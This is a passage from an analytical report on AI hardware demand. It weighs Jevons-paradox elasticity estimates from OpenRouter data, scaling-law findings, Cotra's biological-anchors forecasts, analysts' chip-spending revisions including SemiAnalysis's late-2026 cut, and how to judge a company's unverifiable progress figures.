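| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

By the last full week of November 2026, the total had reached 250 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

The companies that buy most of the chips didn't cut back either. Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest US cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. That is an increase of at least 54%. Jassy, who had warned about capacity, also called the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking".

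Taboga describes these developments as the "Jevons paradox in practice". They show that anyone who expected chip sales to shrink after R1 was wrong. But the Jevons paradox explains them only if efficiency gains caused demand to grow, and it could have grown for other reasons.

Suppose demand for AI computing would have grown fivefold without any efficiency gain, because models had become good enough for new kinds of work. A sixfold efficiency gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would then cut hardware demand by 59% from what it would otherwise have been. Chip sales would still roughly double (5 × 0.41 ≈ 2), much as Nvidia's revenue did. Growth was also under way before R1. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

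Some evidence for the paradox compares price and spending changes over different periods. In June 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, spoke of the "Jevons paradox in action". In support, Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. These figures do not give an elasticity, because the price change covers three years and the spending change covers half a year.

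OpenRouter is also only one marketplace. Its customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models, and it doesn't cover ChatGPT subscriptions or large companies' negotiated contracts. A marketplace can also grow just because more people hear of it. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found that OpenRouter's token volume had grown no faster than the volume Google reports across all its products. But its paid revenue had grown faster than that of the largest AI developers, so its spending figures are probably less typical than its token counts.

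### Agents and the price of a token

Much of the growth in tokens came from agents, which call a model many times to finish one job. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key by its pattern of use. Keys with agent-like use accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Their requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for keys with human-like use.

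Cheaper tokens made agents more affordable, but models also became better at working on their own. The OpenRouter report attributes the growth mainly to autonomous agents, and also to better open-weight models. If agents would have spread even at the old prices, the elasticity formula overstates how much of the growth falling prices caused.

The fall in price is also partly misleading, because cached tokens, which cost less, make up more of the total. Between early January and late November 2026, OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84%. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, and the service can usually take most of that text from its cache. An uncached input token costs customers nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one.

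The average price customers pay per token can fall even if nobody cuts a price. Suppose a cached token costs 1 unit, and one customer's tokens, which are 10% output and 90% uncached input, cost 10 units on average. Another customer runs an agent whose tokens are 1% output, 9% uncached input and 90% cached input, and these cost 1.9 units on average. As customers move from the first kind of use to the second, the average price drops by 81%. The mixes are invented, but input did make up 99% of agents' tokens in October. Zhang and colleagues also found that the posted prices of existing models don't fall on average. The price of a given quality falls by about 70% a year because new, cheaper models arrive.

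Cached tokens also need much less calculation than new ones, so a 52-fold rise in tokens means a much smaller rise in computing. This is one reason OpenRouter's traffic could grow about 109-fold in 18 months while Nvidia's revenue less than doubled in the year to April 2026. Nvidia also sells chips for training, which these token counts don't include.

### Measured elasticities

To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices. Because the model is identical, its quality can't explain why one host gets more traffic. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated a price elasticity of 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.5.

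Even 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole, because when a host cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more traffic, much of that traffic comes from other hosts of the same model and doesn't add to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. They don't rule it out over several years, because companies need time to decide what to use AI for.

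A discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers 27 July to 14 August, when customers could buy two OpenAI models, Luna and Terra, at half price. With OpenAI's own price cuts from 30 July, Luna became 90% cheaper than before and Terra 60% cheaper. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, a larger model that OpenAI had launched on the same day but that stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold, so excitement about a new release can't explain much of the jump.

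These figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, but here too customers were switching from other models. The two models' share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. Use of most rival models still grew slightly in absolute terms, so some of the extra traffic may have been new, but the report doesn't separate it from the marketplace's normal growth.

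OpenRouter also publishes an elasticity for the whole marketplace, which excludes switching between its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), it fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, paid use rose 39% and spending didn't rise. Flat spending on rising use corresponds to an elasticity of about 1, so Kedrosky (2026) was mistaken in *Chart of the Day* to take this as a sign that the elasticity was approaching zero. At zero, spending would have fallen as fast as prices.

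Older estimates of how much use rises when prices fall are similar or lower. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But cheaper models are often worse, so this is weak evidence of how much use would rise if a good model became cheaper. For cloud computing in general, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study.

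The table shows what each elasticity would imply if a sixfold gain were passed on in full and the same elasticity applied to the whole market.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Hardware needed after a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI*, different models | 0.05–0.07 | 0.18–0.19 times as much |
| Recent cloud study | about 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Demirer and colleagues, hosts of one model | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| Discount on Luna | 1.14 | 1.3 |
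| Discount on Terra | 1.88 | 4.8 |
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| OpenRouter's measure, fourth quarter of 2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| OpenRouter's measure, second quarter of 2026 | 5.5 | about 3,200 |

The last row can't be right, because no sixfold efficiency gain would make the world buy 3,200 times as many chips. Most of the growth in that quarter must have had causes other than price. Those causes were probably still present in the fourth quarter, so 1.2 looks too high as well.

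Over a few months, the best guess for the whole market seems to be an elasticity slightly below 1, since the most careful estimate is close to 1 and includes switching. Over several years it could well be higher. If the elasticity is anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, a sixfold efficiency gain would leave hardware demand at 0.58 to 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been. That range includes both the pessimists' view in January 2025 and Nadella's.

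Hardware demand can grow even when spending is flat. Chips provide more computing power per dollar each year. OpenRouter's customers have also moved to open-weight models, which handled 78% of tokens in late November 2026 but received only about a quarter of the spending. Many companies compete to host these models, probably at thin profit margins, so more of each dollar goes to hardware.

Whether the hardware pays for itself depends more on how much customers spend than on how many tokens they use. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, notes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, but that prices have fallen almost as fast, so cheaper tokens alone don't produce the revenue to justify $560 billion of capital expenditure. Tunguz reports more encouraging data from customers of the payments company Ramp, whose token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. If revenue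 stalled for long, buyers would eventually have to order fewer chips, even if usage kept growing.

### Rebound in energy use

Researchers have studied rebound for much longer in energy than in AI, and in energy it is often partial. People who buy a more efficient car may drive further, but they usually still burn less fuel than before, partly because they have only so many places to go. Researchers also count growth in the wider economy and indirect effects, such as a driver spending the fuel savings on a flight.

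Computing may be different. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites Galvin's argument that electronics can show large rebounds because cheap calculation leads people to invent new applications. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, Meta found that its data centres' electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. However, Meta couldn't observe how many of those uses its engineers would have built anyway.

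*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres in general grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%, so energy per unit of work must have fallen by about 61% to 73%. One could call this a success for efficiency, because energy use grew far less than the workload, or an example of the Jevons paradox, because total energy use rose. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing how much the workload would have grown without the efficiency gains.

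### Hardware that can lose while the total grows

The Jevons argument is about AI hardware as a whole, and it can fail for a single component. Suppose memory accounts for 30% of the cost of running a task, and a new method halves the memory needed. The cost of the task then falls by only 15%. Even at a generous demand elasticity of 1.5, people run just 28% more tasks. Demand for processors also rises by 28%, but demand for memory falls by 36% because each task needs half as much.

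Memory makers would break even in this example if the elasticity were about 4.3. The Jevons paradox, which some analysts cited to defend memory shares after TurboQuant, is therefore a much stronger argument for processors than for memory. It would work for memory if a memory shortage was limiting the whole service, or if developers used the freed space for much longer texts, as they may well have done.

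A gain in training efficiency could also affect hardware sales unevenly. Training a large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips, while a finished model can run on a much smaller group. If training became far cheaper and the resulting models attracted more users, sales of inference chips could rise while sales of the most expensive networking equipment fell.

Demand may also move to different chips. Taboga says OpenAI designed its open-weight gpt-oss models to run on minimal hardware, including consumer GPUs. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and companies that host other people's models can choose whichever chips serve them most cheaply. The four leading US labs handled about 39 times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, so they didn't need less hardware, but they accounted for less than half of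 the growth. If the companies serving the rest prefer cheaper chips, Nvidia could lose sales even as the market expands.

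## How far have expert forecasts of AI hardware been revised, and why?

If the elasticity of demand could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, an expert can defend a forecast of either more or less hardware after an efficiency gain, so it isn't surprising that forecasts keep changing. Researchers mostly estimate how much compute a given level of AI will take, while industry analysts estimate how much companies will spend on chips. Some estimates from both groups have changed several-fold within a few years. Technical findings explain much of the change in the researchers' estimates but little in the analysts'.

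### The scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how a model's loss falls as the model, its training text and its compute grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

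Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much compute as DeepMind's older Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over 7 points more than Gopher.

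The paper estimated the best split in three ways, and one of the three contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, read the data points off one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. The published version fitted the points badly. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

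loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became.

By this formula, a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would match GPT-3's loss. Training it would take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 40% less than GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23. Running it would take less than a quarter of the compute per token, because it has less than a quarter of the parameters.

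Hoffmann and colleagues' finding lowered the compute needed for a given quality, but it would have raised the estimate of someone who believed that useful AI needed at least 175 billion parameters. They estimated that training a model of that size properly takes 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times the compute OpenAI had used for one.

The mistake that Besiroglu and colleagues found had a much smaller effect on hardware. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the faulty estimate implied a model with about 40 billion parameters, instead of the roughly 70 billion implied by the corrected formula. A developer who followed the faulty estimate would have used about 13% more compute than needed to reach the same quality, or about 28% more with a budget 100 times as large. Chinchilla was the right size because DeepMind had relied on the other two methods.

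Researchers still disagreed about why Kaplan and colleagues had got a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed how the learning rate fell during training, a mistake similar to judging a baseline before its run has finished. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the discrepancy and found other causes, including a compute count that left out the model's last layer and poorly chosen settings for small models.

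The 20-to-1 rule also minimises only the computation used in training. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, since each request will then need less computation. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter, although the rule was designed for models that use all their parameters at once.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to build AI that transforms the economy, which scaling laws don't show. She used the human brain and evolution as guides, or "biological anchors". The low end was the calculation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, and the high end was all the calculation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates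 in between, based on training a neural network that runs on about as much compute as a brain. She combined these with forecasts of chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending, and put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050.

Two years later, she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so partly because deep learning had kept improving with scale and she had become more optimistic that fairly simple training would be enough. Part of the change also came from the definition, because she was now picturing a less demanding threshold, AI that could automate AI research.

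Cotra also found that her 2020 starting estimate of compute per dollar had been almost 10 times too low. She had based it on an old chip, and a newer one offered two to three times as much compute for the money. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and they were running their chips closer to peak speed. These three changes, of roughly 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, multiply to 9.4. Most of the correction did not come from laboratory results. It equaled about eight years of progress at the rate she had expected, with compute per dollar doubling every two and a half years.

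In a discussion published in November 2023, Cotra gave a median estimate of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, or about 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. This 36-year range was much wider than Cotra's revision of her own forecast.

Forecasts from large surveys have also changed quickly. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047. Testing DeepSeek's effect would require a panel that answered the same question just before and just after January 2025. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, began in mid-2025, too late for that comparison.

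### Analysts' forecasts up to the summer of 2026

Industry analysts raised their forecasts repeatedly, including after DeepSeek's release.

| Forecaster and date of revision | What it counts | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, August 2025 | GPUs, other AI chips, and ordinary processors with AI hardware | $151 billion in 2029 | $207 billion in 2025, $286 billion in 2030 |
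| TechInsights, January 2026 | AI processors and accelerator cards for data centres | over $500 billion by 2029 | over $500 billion by 2028 |
| Creative Strategies, July 2026 | AI computing chips; the definitions differ somewhat | $125 billion in 2027 (made in June 2023) | $720 billion or $770 billion in 2027 |

The market research firm Omdia made its $151 billion forecast apparently in 2024. According to UKTIN's *Omdia*, the firm's analyst Alexander Harrowell expected growth to slow sharply after 2026, because developers were focusing on smaller models and models of similar size were becoming more efficient. Omdia repeated the efficiency argument in August 2025, but by then the boom in AI infrastructure had forced "a substantial upward revision". It now expected the 2025 figure to exceed its old forecast for 2029 by 37%. Harrowell also named reasoning models as a source of demand.

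The semiconductor research firm TechInsights made the next revision, bringing the $500 billion milestone forward by a year. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) attributes the higher forecast for custom chips to Google's and Amazon's capacity plans and to the growing amount of memory on each chip. The firm expected the market to grow by 35% a year in value but only 18% in volume, which implies that the average price would rise by about 14% a year.

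Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, reviewed old forecasts by his firm, Creative Strategies, and by others. One from March 2023 estimated that companies were likely to build 40 to 60 large models over the next year or two, which would add $10 billion to $15 billion to GPU sales. It left out most of the chips that would later run the models, and agents turned out to need far more of those chips than anyone had expected.

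Bajarin's firm modelled the number of chips that factories could make, but underestimated how much suppliers could charge during a shortage. He now expects the number of semiconductors of all kinds to grow by only 25% to 30% between 2025 and 2028, while their average price nearly triples. Other forecasters made the same mistake with memory chips. One public model from 2024 projected combined 2026 sales of $214 billion for the two main types of memory, whereas Bajarin now expects $550 billion to $570 billion.

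Some early forecasts were too high or close to correct. Technology chiefs in one survey expected nearly all companies to be using AI by the end of 2024, but in later surveys only 39% had it in production in 2025. A January 2024 forecast of total semiconductor sales was 2.3% too high for 2024 and about 10% too low for 2025.

Bajarin warns that only an outcome, not a newer forecast, can prove an older forecast wrong. Judged by outcomes, the $125 billion forecast for 2027 was also too low. Omdia put the market at $123 billion in 2024, and Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, though that includes networking equipment. Bajarin ended by asking whether analysts were still not optimistic enough, less than four months before SemiAnalysis made its big cut.

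### The SemiAnalysis cut of 13 November 2026

SemiAnalysis had been among the most confident forecasters. In mid-2026 its founder, Dylan Patel, said in an interview that the shortage of compute would last because better models create new uses faster than the industry can add chips (summarised by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*). On 19 October, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) predicted in *Datacenters 2027* that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, and mocked the investor Brad Gerstner's "hunch" that it would add about 25.

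On 13 November, 11 days after its previous release, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips for every year from 2027 to 2030. The earlier figures for 2027 and 2029 in this table are worked out from the percentages.

| Year | Earlier forecast | New forecast | Change | Growth on the year before, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about the same | $392 billion | about 0% | n/a |
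| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | about $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | −40% | 16% |

The old totals for 2028 and 2030 come from two short items by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元* and *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. The cuts add up to about $1.6 trillion over four years. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying model only to institutional customers, so the public details come from other people's summaries.

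Lower prices account for about two-thirds of the cut for 2030 and lower volume for one-third, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two effects add up. The forecast area of processor silicon fell by only 15%, so buyers would spend about 29% less per unit of silicon than SemiAnalysis had expected. According to 456X Semi-AI, the price falls start in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, and lower profit margins at Nvidia add to them.

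In the new forecast, the area of silicon still grows by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, but spending grows by only 21% and 5%, so spending per unit of area would fall by about a third each year. Ten months earlier, TechInsights had assumed rising prices, though it counts chips rather than their area, and chips are getting bigger. In 2028, however, lower volume is a larger part of the cut. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of high-bandwidth memory for that year by 30%, slightly more than it cut its forecast of spending.

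Nvidia accounts for most of the reduction. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of the company's computing revenue by 22% for 2027, 39% for 2028, 56% for 2029 and 66% for 2030. For Broadcom, which helps Google and others make their own chips, SemiAnalysis cut its revenue forecast for 2026 to 2030 by 11% and left its shipment forecast unchanged. It did not change its 2027 and 2028 forecasts for Amazon's Trainium chips.

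Even after the cut, SemiAnalysis expected more spending in 2030 than TechInsights' "over $800 billion" probably implies, and over three times as much as Omdia had forecast in August 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026 was already higher than Omdia's for 2030. SemiAnalysis had moved from an extremely high forecast to a fairly high one, but a forecaster who read only the headlines about a 40% cut could easily have concluded that it had become pessimistic about AI hardware.

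### The reasons SemiAnalysis gave

SemiAnalysis's main reasons were slower revenue growth and tighter financing. The leading AI labs' annualised revenue had grown by less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, so SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the compute they would add to an amount their revenue could plausibly pay for. Lenders and shareholders had also become more cautious, especially about projects not backed by a large cloud company.

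SemiAnalysis remained more optimistic than most about the labs' revenue, but it cut the forecast because companies can build only what investors will finance, which depends on what investors believe. A reassessment can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. If enough lenders come to think that AI will need fewer chips, some data centres will not be built, even if AI models could have used them.

Regulation mattered less, according to SemiAnalysis, but it is easier to trace. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 1 November 2026) forecast that the US would add 62.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. Texas, with almost 30% of the total, had frozen an important type of environmental permit in September. About 30 gigawatts would be in states with a pause if candidates who wanted one won every governor's race in which such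 a candidate was running, compared with 5.7 gigawatts if the less restrictive candidates won.

Two days later, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did well in states with many data centres, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Lee (2026), in *US voters' backlash against data centers tests AI growth and Musk's empire*, linked the results to anger over how much electricity and water data centres use. SemiAnalysis then pushed back its forecast for 5.8 gigawatts of capacity that it had expected between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is about 9% of the capacity it had forecast for the US in 2028, although the two periods only partly overlap.

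By 9 December SemiAnalysis had cut its 2028 forecast again, to $590 billion, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026). SemiAnalysis now expected the world outside China to add 38 gigawatts of AI computing in 2028, down from 50.5. OpenAI accounted for 6 of the 12.5 gigawatts removed and Meta for 2, while Anthropic's share stayed the same. The labs had added $35 billion of annualised revenue in the second quarter and $33 billion in the third, and SemiAnalysis thought they might add only $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. It also said OpenAI's prospects could recover if the company released a much stronger model.

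The article also gives SemiAnalysis's 2027 forecast as $726 billion, but in November it was $627 billion. Either SemiAnalysis raised it by 16% while cutting its 2028 forecast, or someone swapped two digits. Spending would fall by 19% in 2028 if the 2027 figure is $726 billion, but by only 6% if it is $627 billion.

Other evidence from these weeks was mixed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips by about 29%. But DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reported that AWS had also sold a good part of its capacity for 2028.

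### The November sell-off

The cut came out the day after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) said the board had been investigating his conduct. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over while the company looked for a permanent successor. On 16 November, the next trading day after the cut, the US government restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies (Patience, 2026, *No Leather Jacket Required*).

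Chip shares fell sharply that day, with the PHLX Semiconductor Index losing more than 3% in early trading. By late morning in New York, Micron was down 5.6%, Broadcom 3.8% and Nvidia 2.4%. International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026) called Huang's resignation the main cause. The other causes it listed included the SemiAnalysis cut, high bond yields, an analyst's downgrade of Broadcom, and a judge's decision to let a price-fixing lawsuit against memory makers go ahead.

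The losses don't match the forecast cuts very well. SemiAnalysis had cut its forecasts for Nvidia sharply and barely changed Broadcom's, yet Broadcom's shares fell further. Nvidia may already have lost more in the days before, and the downgrade surely hurt Broadcom, so this is only weak evidence that investors were reacting to something else. With so much news in three trading days, nobody can say how much of the fall the forecast caused.

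The resignation could also have affected hardware purchases directly. Kedrosky (2026), in *Five Post-Noise Notes on Nvidia*, calls Nvidia the "central bank of AI" because it lends to chip buyers, backs their loans and invests in AI labs. He expected Nvidia to do less of this under a more cautious chief executive. But he thought the semiconductor cycle had been turning before Huang left, and that the products Nvidia would sell over the next few years were already in development.

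### Technical and other causes

The table separates the technical causes of the main revisions from the rest.

| Revision | Direction | Technical causes | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | less compute for a given loss | better balance of model size and text | none |
| Cotra, 2022 | earlier date for transformative AI | progress with scale, simpler training | cheaper compute than assumed, lower bar |
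| Omdia, 2025 | up | reasoning models, partly offset by efficiency | infrastructure boom |
| TechInsights, 2026 | up | more memory per chip | Google's and Amazon's plans |
| Creative Strategies, 2026 | up | inference and agents | shortages and higher prices |
| SemiAnalysis, November 2026 | down | none reported for spending | revenue, financing, permits, lower prices |

When the analysts revised their spending forecasts because of changes in technology, they mostly raised them, since reasoning models and agents use more compute. Only Omdia cited efficiency as a reason for lower demand, and it still nearly doubled its long-term forecast.

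Technical progress may have contributed indirectly to the SemiAnalysis cuts. In December, SemiAnalysis wrote that the labs' token volumes were still rising but that falling prices were reducing the revenue from that growth. If efficiency gains made the lower prices possible, they helped lower the forecast by reducing revenue. One would expect this when the elasticity of demand is close to 1. SemiAnalysis also cut its 2030 power forecast by about a third, and about 60% of that reduction came from expecting future chips to draw less power than it had previously assumed.

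### Testing whether forecasters change their minds too much

A large revision isn't a mistake if the news justified it. The test for overreaction that researchers applied to S&P 500 options works without anyone having to judge the news. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give its exact form. For a yes-or-no question to which someone gives probability p, they define

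uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the person puts the probability at 50%, and falls to zero when they are sure. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

Suppose someone puts the chance that chip sales will fall in 2028 at 50%, and expects the next report to move this to 60% or 40% with equal probability. Either change has a movement of 0.1², or 0.01, and reduces uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.24. If the estimate rises to 60% and the next report is equally likely to move it to 70% or 50%, movement is again 0.01. Uncertainty would fall to 0.21 at 70% or rise to 0.25 at 50%, so on average it would be 0.23, again a reduction of 0.01.

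The rule works because a rational person's current probability must be the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. For example, someone who expects to be more worried tomorrow should already have become more worried.

The investor in an earlier example raised the probability of low demand from 10% to 37% after DeepSeek's announcement. If that investor later returns to 10%, the movement is 2 × 0.27², or about 0.146. Uncertainty at 10% is 0.09, so this one reversal would produce more movement than a rational person would expect in total before the question is settled. A rise to 18% and back would produce only 0.013.

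One such scare could still be bad luck. When a rational person's probability reaches 37%, the event should happen 37% of the time, so someone who starts at 10% has at most a 27% chance (10 ÷ 37) of ever reaching 37%. By similar reasoning, the chance of then falling back to 10% is at most 70%, so the whole round trip has a probability of up to 19%. Three round trips in a row have a probability below 1% and would be good evidence of overreaction.

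Forecasters can also change their minds too slowly. Someone who goes from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has a movement of only 0.05, while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. If this happens often, they could have predicted the later steps from the earlier ones. The analysts' long run of upward revisions from 2023 to mid-2026 looks more like this mistake, though most of those revisions followed the same boom, so together they may count as little more than one case.

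A similar rule applies to forecasts of an amount, where the squared revisions should on average add up to the fall in the forecast's variance. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2028 went from about $1.04 trillion to $758 billion and then to $590 billion in just over five weeks. SemiAnalysis would have expected that much movement before the end of 2028 only if its initial range was very wide, roughly $700 billion to $1.6 trillion for one standard deviation either way. Even then, those five weeks would have accounted for all the expected movement, with two years still to go. SemiAnalysis may have been that uncertain, and the five weeks were unusually eventful, but a single published figure doesn't show how uncertain it was.

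The best data for the test would be daily probabilities from a forecasting platform or prediction market on questions about hardware, such as whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a given quarter will exceed $100 billion. The test would need dozens of questions, because the rule holds only on average, and each would need a clear outcome. Nvidia's option prices already give daily probabilities, but for its share price, which can also move for reasons unrelated to hardware, such as its chief executive resigning. Analysts could make their forecasts testable by publishing a range with every figure and keeping old forecasts public.

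## How should a forecaster weigh a company figure that cannot be verified?

On 22 November 2026, during the sell-off in chip shares, OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text. According to the chart, the models had been improving about seven times faster since early that year, but nobody outside the company could check the data. Forecasters who ignore such figures lose some of the best information about leading models, because often only the companies have it, but simply accepting them lets the company determine the forecast.

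A forecaster does better to start by stating exactly what the company claims, then find out how often similar claims have held up, and then ask how likely the company would be to publish the figure if it were false or selective. The next step is to make any partial checks that are possible, before changing the forecast.

### What OpenAI's chart measures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the data to argue that AI companies should use a common measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The chart shows the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss researchers use to compare optimisers. It covers base models, which have finished pre-training but not the reinforcement learning that follows.

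Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in the test text gives

log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

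The test text was a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps private so that its models can't have memorised it from the web. Two days after OpenAI's post, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Ajeya Cotra also wrote the biological anchors report. The paper describes results for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

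If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50% (a log-perplexity of 0.69), a year of improvement at the old rate would raise that probability to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%.

OpenAI's claim is therefore about one measure on one set of code. It doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast, or that training has become seven times as efficient. Raschka welcomed the chart but would have liked to see the same data plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI did not provide.

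Even a company that announces an efficiency gain may not make clear what the figure means. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company can report a gain of about 3.3 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. But if the company also trains a model with the new methods on the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, and the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, the gain at that budget is 2.5 times. Both figures are correct, but the second applies to a developer who can't afford a larger run.

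### Choosing a base rate

Independent retests suggest that a new training method has at most a one in eight chance of keeping its full advertised gain. That base rate doesn't apply well to OpenAI's chart, which shows measurements of finished models rather than a claim that a new idea will work elsewhere.

Company figures that outsiders later checked are a closer comparison. DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's puzzle score largely held up, but Sakana's hundredfold speed-up and Google's claim that TurboQuant lost no accuracy at 3 bits did not.

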